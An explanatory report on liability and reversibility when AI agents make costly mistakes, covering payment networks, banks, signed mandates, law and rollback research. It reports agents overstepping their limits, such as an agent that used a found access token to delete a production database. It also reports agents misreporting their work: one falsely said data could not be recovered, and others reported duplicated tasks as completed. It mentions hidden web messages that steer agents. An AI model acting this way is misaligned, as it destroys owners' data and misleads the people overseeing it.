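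American Express's promise depends on what counts as an error. If an error is a departure from the recorded intent, the promise covers a flight to Dallas but not the Denver flight, which matched the record. If errors also include choices that no sensible traveller would want, the promise covers losses caused by customers' own vague instructions. The investigator may also not know what was in the shopping cart, because merchants don't have to share its contents, as the American Express executive Luke Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

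| | Visa | Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Public rulebook, since April 2026 | Agent Pay programme | Developer kit and purchase protection, April 2026 |
| Agent goes wrong within its limits | Cardholder is responsible | Ordinary dispute grounds apply | Company promises to protect eligible customers |
| Main gap | No dispute category for misread instructions | Processing rules don't mention agents | Unclear what counts as an error |

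Smaller merchants face the same uncertainty. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it is largely unresolved how the merchant, the bank and the agent platform split losses once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud. Large merchants can shift the risk to the platform by contract, Goodwin notes, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

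### The banks' answer

Banks have started to set their own rules. In November 2026, Wells Fargo updated its online terms to tell customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase went further and began blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

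Both decisions make sense for the banks. When a customer disputes an agent's purchase, the bank sees a valid card and an approved charge but not the instruction the customer gave the agent. Blocking shared card details pushes customers toward agents that use tokens, which at least let the bank know that an agent was involved. But the Wells Fargo terms leave the loss with the customer, who is least able to find out why the agent chose as it did.

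At a banking conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney said instead that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider can see the agent's logs, can correct the fault for every user at once, and can spread the cost of errors across all of them. Britain's experience with bank transfer scams offers some support, because the banks that received the most scam payments tightened their checks once they had to pay for them.

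The proposal wouldn't help the Denver customer, whose agent stayed within its limits. If the law also made providers liable for disappointing choices, they would probably ask users to approve every purchase, which would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

### What a signed instruction proves

Most of these disputes depend on what the customer asked for, and payment companies want to record the request when it is made. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, does this with signed documents called mandates. In the Denver case, it would work roughly as follows.

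1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate, which gives the purpose, the price limit, the permitted merchants and an expiry time. The customer approves it on her phone, and the phone signs it with a cryptographic key.
2. The agent finds a flight, and a cart mandate records exactly what the airline is offering and at what price.
3. If the customer is available, she signs the cart as well. If she isn't, the intent mandate she signed earlier allows the agent to go ahead without her.
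4. The bank or network can later check that the cart falls within the intent, and that nobody has altered either document since it was signed.

In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a similar system it developed with Google. It links the customer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one signed record, and shows each company only the parts it needs.

Such a record settles some disputes completely. If the customer signed for "Denver" and the agent bought a ticket to Dallas, the mandate proves her case, which would otherwise rest on her word alone. It also proves the airline's case if she signed for Denver but claims she said Dallas. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol also makes it harder for an attacker to change the instruction on its way from the customer to the payment system.

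But the clearest breaches should rarely lead to disputes. A computer can compare $620 with a $500 limit before the payment goes through, so Visa's protocol rejects payments outside the customer's limits. The remaining disputes will mostly concern things that nobody wrote down, such as a 10 a.m. meeting. The record weakens the customer's case in these disputes, because it shows that the agent followed every instruction she signed.

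A signature doesn't prove that the customer read or understood the mandate. If the agent drafted it from a spoken request and left out a detail, she may have signed something that didn't match her request. The record will show that the agent bought the 3 p.m. arrival, but not whether it considered a flight at 8 a.m. for $40 more or why it passed that flight over. The agent might have followed a hidden message on a travel website meant to steer agents to a particular fare, and the purchase could still satisfy both mandates.

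The agent's own account of its reasoning would only partly close this gap. TinyFish wants disputes to include such evidence, and a log could reveal an obvious mistake. But a language model's explanation of a choice doesn't always match how it made the choice, so the explanation should count for less than the signed instruction.

Asking the customer better questions before the purchase would help more than gathering better evidence afterwards. The 2025 version of Google's protocol lets the intent mandate require that a purchase be refundable. If the customer had chosen that option, the agent could only have bought a refundable fare or nothing, and she could have cancelled on the third day without blaming anyone.

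Banks and shops want more records anyway. Six banks asked in September 2026 for an auditable trail from the customer's request to the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In November Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, began giving them more evidence for fighting chargebacks on agents' orders (PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026)). PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new open standard that records the seller's terms an agent agreed to and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. In the Denver case, that pause could have let the customer see the word "non-refundable" before she paid.

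### The American rule on errors in automated transactions

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, already lets people cancel some purchases they make by mistake from automated sellers. The Act also recognises contracts that programs make with each other, even if no person knew about them.

The section protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review. She may cancel the purchase if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side that she did not intend the purchase and follow its instructions for returning what she received. She cannot cancel if she has used or benefited from what she received. A seller cannot remove this right through its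 terms and conditions.

Suppose a traveller types 22 instead of 2 into an airline's chatbot, which charges her for 22 tickets without showing her a summary. If she reports the mistake as soon as she notices it and uses none of the tickets, she can cancel. She would not have this right if the chatbot had shown her the order and asked her to confirm. The rule therefore matters little in ordinary online shopping, where almost every shop has a confirmation page.

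The Denver case doesn't fit because the customer's agent, not the customer, dealt with the airline's program, and the agent made the mistake. She might argue that the agent belonged to its provider, so she made her own error, an incomplete request, while dealing with someone else's program. Even if a court agreed, she could at most cancel her instruction to the provider, and the airline would still have sold the ticket in good faith.

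The confirmation page causes a further difficulty, because an airline that shows one to every buyer has offered a chance to correct errors, even if the buyer's agent clicks through it in a fraction of a second. The drafters were thinking of a person dealing directly with a machine, and the section gives almost no protection to someone who buys through an agent.

The act leaves other errors to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. American courts generally release a buyer from a one-sided mistake only if the seller caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline that sells a $420 seat for $420 has no reason to suspect a mistake. The result would be different if an agent had ordered 40 seats on one flight for one passenger. As in Quoine's case in Singapore, a sufficiently strange order may matter more than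 either program's instructions.

### The British consultation

In a consultation published on 14 July 2026, the UK Treasury acknowledged that the Payment Services Regulations 2017 predate payments by AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. In Question 15 it asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent to payments and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but the government has not proposed an answer.

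The wording of a customer's consent matters because it affects who bears the loss. Under the 2017 regulations, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She can consent to a series of payments as well as a single one. If her general instruction to an agent counts as consent to everything it buys, she bears the whole loss. If a payment outside her instructions counts as unauthorised, her bank bears nearly all of it, although the bank has no way to check what she told the agent.

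The government has committed to revoking the detailed rules on how banks confirm a customer's identity, so that the Financial Conduct Authority can replace them with rules that focus on outcomes. The new rules could make it easier to accept an approval the customer gave days before the agent paid.

The 2017 regulations also contain a narrower rule that suits agents fairly well. For payments made through the merchant, such as card payments, the payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if she had not authorised an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This covers a hotel that bills £900 for a £200 stay, and it could cover an agent that pays an excessive price under a loose instruction. It doesn't cover an unwanted flight at a normal fare. Extending the reasonable-expectation test from the price to the purchase itself would help the Denver customer,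 but merchants would then have to refund people whose agents had made bad purchases.

### Payments with no dispute process

Agents can also pay without a card. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in stablecoins, and the website delivers, without human involvement. The payment settles at once, and neither the payer nor the merchant has any right to reverse it.

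Agents' payments are often tiny, which makes a remedy harder to design. An agent that mistakenly pays 10 cents for the same web page 50,000 times has lost $5,000, but no single payment is worth disputing. Knight Capital's loss, though far larger, also accumulated over many erroneous trades.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only at the request of a court or the police, according to FBT Gibbons, and a user whose agent bought the wrong thing has no crime to report. Regulation may not change this soon. The British government plans to bring stablecoins issued in the UK into its payment rules, but not those issued abroad unless it has formally recognised the issuing country's regime. Some shopping protocols for agents work with either cards or stablecoins, so a user who doesn't think about the payment method could lose the right to a chargeback because the agent picked the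 cheaper one.

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger tokens worth about $250,000 at the market price. The agent held cryptocurrency in its own wallet and talked to strangers on the social network X. One of them asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $300, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent instead sent him around 52 million of its own LOBSTAR tokens, roughly 5% of all those in existence. It had apparently restarted after a software error and lost track of what its wallet held.

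The recipient sold the tokens quickly, but so few people were trading them that he got only about $40,000. Even if he had returned all of it, most of the loss would have remained. His buyers had paid the going price on an open market and had no reason to give anything back. The agent's owner might have had a fair claim in court, since the recipient had asked for a few hundred dollars and was owed nothing. But there was no bank to ask for a reversal, and the tokens were sold before anyone could have asked a judge for help.

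## Which AI agent actions can be undone?

Payments are a small part of what AI agents do, and the agents' other actions range from fully reversible to permanent. An agent's owner can usually restore a private file exactly and can offset a card charge with a refund, but can do very little about an email that a stranger has read. Many actions can be undone only for a while. For example, correcting a wrong address in a customer record undoes the mistake only if nobody has shipped a parcel there yet.

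### One agent's afternoon

Suppose an agent does the office work for a small company that rents out party tents. The owner is away until 4 p.m., and the agent makes six mistakes between 1 and 2 p.m.

| Time | Mistake | Can the owner undo it at 4 p.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Puts wrong prices in a private file | Yes, exactly, from an earlier version |
| 1:10 | Changes the wrong customer's delivery address | Yes, exactly, if nobody has used the new address |
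| 1:20 | Sends a calendar invitation for the wrong day | Only by cancelling it and apologising |
| 1:30 | Charges a customer's card $300 too much | Only by a refund |
| 1:40 | Emails one customer's quote to another | No |
| 1:50 | Deletes the bookings database | Only if a backup survives |

Most of these answers follow from Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.

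The price list meets all three conditions if the software kept an earlier version. The address meets them only until someone acts on it. If the database logs old values, the owner can restore the right address at 4 p.m. and the customer will never know. But if a driver read the record at 3 p.m. and set off, the owner also has to call the driver back and pay for the wasted trip.

The invitation fails the third condition as soon as the customer opens it. Deleting the event clears it from both calendars, but the customer may already have arranged an afternoon off work. The card charge fails too, because the owner cannot erase an entry from someone else's statement. The owner can refund the $300, and if the owner refuses, the customer can dispute the charge through the bank.

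The email is the worst of the six in one respect, because the recipient now knows what another customer pays, even if they delete the quote at the owner's request. Restoring the database depends almost entirely on the first condition. A midnight backup restores every booking except that morning's, which the owner has to rebuild from emails and memory.

Restoring a system to its earlier state does not undo every mistake. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must get approval from a review board before making an irreversible change to a company's systems. If the agent goes ahead without approval, somebody can set the record back to its earlier status, but the agent will still have acted without the board's consent. The study distinguishes this from damage that the agent's tools cannot repair, such as a deletion or a message sent outside the company.

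### Disagreement over what counts as irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools that agents use to work with databases, payment services, web browsers and other software, and sorted the tools into five classes.

| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The tool only reads or previews | 333 |
| Restorable | The user can put everything back exactly | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 |
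| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. This probably overstates the danger, because the registry normally starts from the broadest effect a tool can have. A database tool that accepts any command counts as irreversible even if an agent only uses it to correct a spelling mistake.

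The ratings are shaky. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample, and only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, yet Sufi placed only two tools of any kind in that class. The comparison is poor evidence for or against the registry's accuracy, because Sufi helped write the study and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. It does show how much the ratings depend on assumptions, such as whether to count an outsider who might have seen a change but probably didn't.

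Researchers classify sent emails differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into similar classes and call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Which class fits depends on the mistake. A correction fixes an email that gave the wrong date, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's price.

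Payments also differ in whether they can be undone. Card networks can reverse most card purchases long after settlement, but a stablecoin payment to a stranger is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they list a settled financial transaction as irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no plan can avoid the cost of offsetting it, and that if the action was irreversible, no plan can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, so the result's practical value depends on classifying each action correctly.

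Software that runs agents often has little information about which actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for an action that someone can offset at a cost. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, 118 of the classifications differed from the registry. For 20 tools, the labels would have let an agent act alone where the registry required a person's approval.

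Users seem to like seeing such classes on screen. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. It also lets users list what must stay untouched, such as a booked flight when a meeting moves by a day. The 37 participants felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more than they did with an ordinary chat interface. But the researchers replayed the same actions in both versions, so the agent did equally well in each. The study therefore measured users' confidence, and an increase in it would do harm if the labels were wrong.

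### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which a model uses a piece of software, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic's figure is much lower than the share of irreversible tools in the registry, which is about 21%. The registry counts each tool once, while Anthropic counts each use, and agents read and search far more often than they send or delete.

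The rate of irreversible calls averages 0.8% but probably varies widely between agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a programmer's agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and the user can easily reverse those edits. If no software engineering calls were irreversible, the rate among the others would be about 1.6%. An agent that answers customers' emails could take an irreversible action every few minutes.

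The measurement has other weaknesses. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the actions, and privacy rules kept staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The company could not always tell real actions from tests, so a trade that looked final may never have taken place. The data cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and the company expects agents to take on riskier work as they spread beyond programming.

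Anthropic also judged each call on its own, but a sequence of reversible steps can have an irreversible result, for example when an agent changes a price, publishes the price list and accepts an order.

### When restoring the old version does damage

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests show why an undo button is not enough, even for an agent's work on its owner's files. They had an agent edit a file, and in some versions of the test a second person then edited it too. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

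| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

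Restoring a saved copy is the most obvious remedy and the most dangerous. It brought back the original file every time, so a check that compared only the file before and after would have recorded a success. Merging worked best, but when two people have written different versions of the same line, a person has to choose between them.

Tests on Git, a system programmers use to record successive versions of their code, produced an odder failure. An agent saved a change, and then a colleague saved another. When the researchers ran the usual command for undoing the latest change, it removed the colleague's entry from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file remained on disk.

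In a database, the agent created a new table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also erased that row. A more careful method changed an individual value back only if it still matched what the agent had written. This restored the right value when someone had edited a different row, and it left the record alone when someone had edited the same one. For the tent company's address, if the customer telephoned at 2 p.m. with a new address, the program would not overwrite it with the old one at 4 p.m.

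Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. These were small experiments on made-up files, and in each one the later edit had finished before the recovery began. In real use, colleagues may still be typing while the recovery runs, which makes it harder.

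### Compensating actions, from databases to AI agents

Database engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A long transaction, such as one that updates thousands of accounts, can hold up everyone else who needs the same records. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, called a saga. The database guarantees that it will either complete all of these transactions or run compensating transactions to make up for the ones already done.

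Suppose a travel company's system books a flight and then a hotel, but finds no car available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. Such systems usually cancel in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. However, each booking took effect as soon as the system made it. If the booking held the flight's last seat for ten minutes, another traveller may have seen "sold out" and taken the train, and cancelling the flight doesn't reverse that.

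Chang and Geng adapted the idea for groups of AI agents in *SagaLLM* (2025). Their system keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations and uses it to find what else to compensate when one fails. It also stores the reasons for each decision and the details needed for a compensating action, because language models tend to lose track of such details in long tasks. In the travel example, the system needs the hotel's booking number an hour after an agent last used it.

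*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions when it plans the work, so a mistake in the plan may stay hidden until something fails. The paper also describes STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud services. STRATUS divides each repair into limited steps, saves a checkpoint before each step, and lists the actions taken. If a severity score shows that things have got worse, an undo agent reverses the listed actions, starting with the most recent.

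POLAR uses reversibility to decide whether an agent may act. A person first writes down, for each tool, what would undo its effects and how well. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a series of steps that would reverse the change and scores the series from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. The version Kang and colleagues tested blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

Suppose an agent plans to book a flight with a small cancellation fee, and whoever wrote the list has given cancellation a score of 0.9. POLAR allows the booking. If the plan also includes emailing the itinerary to a client, that step scores 0, so the whole plan scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

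The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using six AI models. Scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, a stronger one, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the same tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop.

Kang and colleagues also built a simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which lists compensating actions in advance. It improved scores in seven of the 18 combinations and lowered them in all six that involved the two models with the best airline and shop scores. Neither method looks attractive for a capable agent on this evidence. A likely reason is that customers often request actions that cannot be undone, and an agent that refuses them all fails those customers. But the scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented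 harm, and a company might accept fewer completed tasks to avoid one disastrous mistake.

Zhai and colleagues studied what to do when a user changes a request halfway through a task. Their program finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request, undoes everything from that point on, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as many finished steps.

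They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, this is the cheapest place to cut, but the proof only compares places to cut and does not consider undoing only some of the actions after the cut. Suppose the tent company's owner had objected only to the 1:20 invitation, and the 1:30 charge had been correct. The program would still refund the charge. A graph like SagaLLM's could show that the charge did not depend on the invitation, so the program could leave the charge in place.

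*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next, and found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information but only 27 that dealt with any form of rollback. Rollback here includes correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey calls the last of these rarer still, although it matters most.

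The count covers only research works, but some companies already sell products that can undo an agent's changes. Rubrik, a security firm, released a feature in August 2025 that returns files, databases and code to their state before an agent changed them, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). But Rubrik's head of AI said that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to reverse, so the gap in the research exists in products too.

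### Deleted data that came back

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud host, which describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, so Railway's system accepted the deletion command.

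Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel them. A deletion command sent by a program took effect at once and also made the customer's backups look as if they had gone. Railway nevertheless recovered the data, "apparently in full", as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. The data may have come from the separate copies Railway keeps for disasters such as fires.

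Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. Had these delays been in place earlier, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion itself. Recovering the data did not undo the 30 hours that PocketOS's customers spent without a working system.

Earlier that month, on 13 April, another Railway customer, posting as antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had sent the same command and deleted the wrong disk, which held a live service's data. The post mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, and the public discussion ended there.

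The two cases may have differed technically, and the user may have got help elsewhere. But after PocketOS's founder described the loss in a widely read post, the host recovered data that its documentation described as permanently deleted. The investors in The DAO also benefited from being hard to ignore. Someone with a smaller audience should assume that an action described as permanent cannot be undone.

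An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. After Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, it told the founder, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore the data. IT Brew reports that Replit reversed the deletion from saved checkpoints. An owner who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand, creating records that could clash with the recovered ones. Replit has since made its agent consult the documentation before answering questions about recovery.

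In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files from copies in Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

The makers of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before its release. Their backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so they have to cut the season again (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Unnamed sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the edit, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Either way, a working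 backup would have let them recover the edit quickly instead of repeating months of work.

### Other agents act on the mistake first

Most of the recovered data had not reached anyone else, so the owners did not have to hurry. But when agents work with other agents, a mistake may have consequences before the agent's owner knows about it.

In that situation, the official reversal window matters less than the time until a person or another agent uses the result. Suppose a colleague opens a shared stock list once every four hours. If the owner notices an agent's error in it after 30 minutes, there is a one in eight chance that the colleague has already seen it. A supplier's agent that checks the list every five minutes will certainly have read the error by then, and may have acted on it several times.

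Each of those actions can lead to others. The tent company's agent changes the wrong customer's address at 1:10. At 1:15 a delivery company's agent reads the record and books a van. At 1:20 the van owner's agent turns down another job for that afternoon. By 4 p.m. the address can still be corrected in ten seconds, but the van owner wants to be paid. In a busier system, if every action set off two more within ten minutes, one mistake would lead to 14 further actions after half an hour and 126 after an hour. Most real chains would stop sooner, but few owners would want to trace even 14 actions.

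Compensation becomes harder as the chain gets longer, because the owner controls less of it. A dependency graph like SagaLLM's can list its own agents' operations, but not a booking that another company's agent made but never reported. The van owner has also done nothing wrong, and is in much the same position as a trader who hedged a purchase that the exchange later cancelled.

Agents also make it less likely that anyone will look for the mistake. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examined tool failures that leave it unclear whether an action went through. An agent that sends an email and gets no confirmation, for example, may send it again. GPT-6 Sol caused a duplicate in 20% of runs with such faults, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 23%.

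Of the 1,279 runs that produced at least one duplicate, 90% ended with the agent reporting the task as completed. In 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so an owner who read the report would have had no reason to check the outbox. A second email to a customer is only embarrassing, but if a second order goes to a supplier's agent, the goods could already have shipped by the time the invoice arrives.

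It is safer to keep an agent's work from outsiders until someone has checked it, so that they cannot act on a mistake. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, helped set up an agent that updates job records for a cleaning company. The agent could overwrite good records, so Combs added a second one that puts new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee can then undo a mistake before it affects anyone's pay. This works well for forms that can wait until the evening, but it would not work for an agent trying to book the last seat on a flight.

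## What does a right of reversal cost in finality, care and trust?

A right of reversal has drawbacks even when nobody uses it. People who run AI agents check them less carefully if somebody else will bear part of the loss from each mistake. Sellers raise their prices to cover the sales they expect to be reversed. Anyone who can cancel a deal after seeing how it turned out will keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones, at the other side's expense. Economists understand these effects fairly well in theory but have measured few of them, and hardly any for AI agents.

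### The proposal for rollbacks

Chan and colleagues want tools that undo an agent's actions and a simple way to request that they be undone. They see three uses. If an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over, a standard process for undoing its actions would protect its user. Undoing can also stop a problem from spreading, as when the administrators of a messaging channel delete a text that hijacks every agent that reads it. Finally, it can make new deals possible, since two people might let their agents trade on condition that the payment goes back if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

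In that last use, reversal creates trust. Someone who would never make a final payment to an unknown agent might make a conditional one.

Chan and colleagues expect resistance from those who would have to reverse the actions. An online merchant can't easily predict demand if customers cancel orders at highly variable rates, and someone has to review the requests. Where the benefits are large enough, governments could intervene, as the US did for fraudulent credit card charges. Some harms can't be undone, such as an injury caused by an agent that controls a robot.

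They also warn that easy access to rollbacks would create moral hazard. Developers would have less reason to build good oversight, users would have less reason to watch their agents, and the cost would fall on whoever ran the rollback system. They briefly suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium, a deductible (a fixed sum per claim) or a co-payment (a share of each loss), though whether that works depends on the amounts.

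### Why free reversal discourages checking

The figures in this illustration are invented. A company's agent places orders, and 2% of them contain a mistake that costs L = $1,000. An employee could check each order for $12, which would cut the error rate to 0.5%. Checking prevents $15 of expected loss per order, so the company does it.

Now suppose a marketplace reverses a mistake with probability q = 80%, free of charge, and the sellers absorb the loss. Each mistake then costs the company (1 − q)L, or $200, on average. Checking still costs $12 but saves the company only $3, so the company stops checking. Mistakes then cost $20 per order in total, of which the sellers bear $16.

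With a deductible D, the company loses (1 − q)L + qD per mistake. Checking saves money when that loss exceeds $800, which requires a deductible above $750. The table shows the company's expected cost per order under different terms.

| Terms | Without checks | With checks | Does the company check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | $20.00 | $17.00 | Yes |
| Free reversal | $4.00 | $13.00 | No |
| Reversal with an $800 deductible | $16.80 | $16.20 | Yes |
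| Reversal for a flat $16 premium | $20.00 | $29.00 | No |
| Premium of $16, or $4 with checks | $20.00 | $17.00 | Yes |

The $800 deductible restores the company's incentive to check its orders, but it provides little insurance because the company is only $200 better off per reversed mistake. If the check cost $4, a deductible of about $83 would be enough. Deductibles therefore work best when checking is cheap. A flat premium gives the company no incentive to check, because it pays the same amount either way. A premium that falls when the company checks its orders works very well, but only if the insurer can see whether it does.

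The illustration assumes that reversal moves the loss to somebody else. When reversal removes the loss instead, taking less care is sensible. If each reversal cost the sellers $50 instead of $1,000, checking would save all parties combined only $3.60 per order, and the company would be right to stop checking. Similarly, most people proofread a private draft less carefully than a letter, and nobody is worse off.

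### Evidence on care

Britain's repayment scheme for scam victims is the best large test so far of whether repayment makes customers careless, and there was no sign that it did. But this finding rests partly on how few claims banks rejected for lack of caution, and banks told Frontier Economics that the rule allowing such rejections was hard to use even when they doubted a customer's care.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect in agents. It tested agents whose tools returned only part of the relevant information, then repeated three of the tests with an action that the user could reverse. In one repeat, four of 13 agents acted more often than in the original test, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, three did, by 29 to 38 points. In the third, 12 agents acted, and 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

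An agent can reasonably act more readily when a mistake is reversible. But if it doesn't tell the owner that it guessed, the owner has no reason to look for a mistake before the reversal window closes.

A deductible falls on the owner, who may have no way to make the agent more careful. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, worry about the developer instead. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation, so a developer who knows that the system can undo mistakes easily may let the agent guess more often. They propose that every rollback permanently mark the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, even if the rollback worked perfectly. They present the danger as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems, and note that researchers still dispute whether seat belts make drivers more reckless through the same effect.

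A permanent record of rollbacks also has drawbacks. An agent with a bad record could return under a new name, and a developer whose reputation suffers with each rollback has a reason to hide mistakes instead of undoing them. Bhatia and Neuman cite aviation's records of near misses as a model, but Chan and colleagues point out that people in aviation are willing to report because their reports are confidential.

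### Making the provider pay

Companies that supply agents currently bear little of the loss from their agents' mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms from mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under those terms, a customer who pays $200 a month could usually recover at most $2,400, even for a lost database.

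Hua and colleagues propose that providers back specific promises with money. A provider might promise that its agent will email only people on an approved list, and deposit funds in a blockchain program to back that promise. A user who spots a violation files a claim and puts down a bond. An independent verifier checks the agent's records, and the user either receives a fixed payout or loses the bond. If the provider fails to produce the records within three days, the user wins the claim.

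This puts the loss on the party best able to fix the agent, but it also tempts users to trick the agent into breaking a promise so they can collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because an agent should keep its rules even when a user tries to mislead it. Each promise pays out at most once per session, but a user who found a reliable trick could open ten sessions, and in their example ten payouts would empty the provider's initial reserve.

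Insurers have begun to sell liability cover for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), which suggests lower premiums for agents with better safeguards. Insurance, the last row of the table above, needs data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to supply some by using an agent's recorded behaviour and work setting to estimate expected losses. Cyber insurers already struggle with sparse records and with losses that hit many customers at once, and insurers of agents will probably face both problems.

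### What sellers add to the price

If customers reverse a share p of a shop's sales and each reversal costs the shop c, the shop has to add about p × c to its price. Suppose a shop buys headphones for $80, and in each dispute it loses the headphones and pays a $20 fee, so c is $100. If customers reverse 2% of sales, the shop must charge everyone about $2 more, including customers who never dispute anything. The exact figure is $2.04, because only the 98% of sales that stand bring in money.

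The real figure for cards appears to be much smaller. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016) uses data from payment processors that handled more than 20% of US card purchases authorised by signature. Chargebacks on Visa and Mastercard were 0.065% of sales by value, or 65 cents for every $1,000, and merchants ended up liable for 70% to 80% of them. According to the study, little research existed on the subject.

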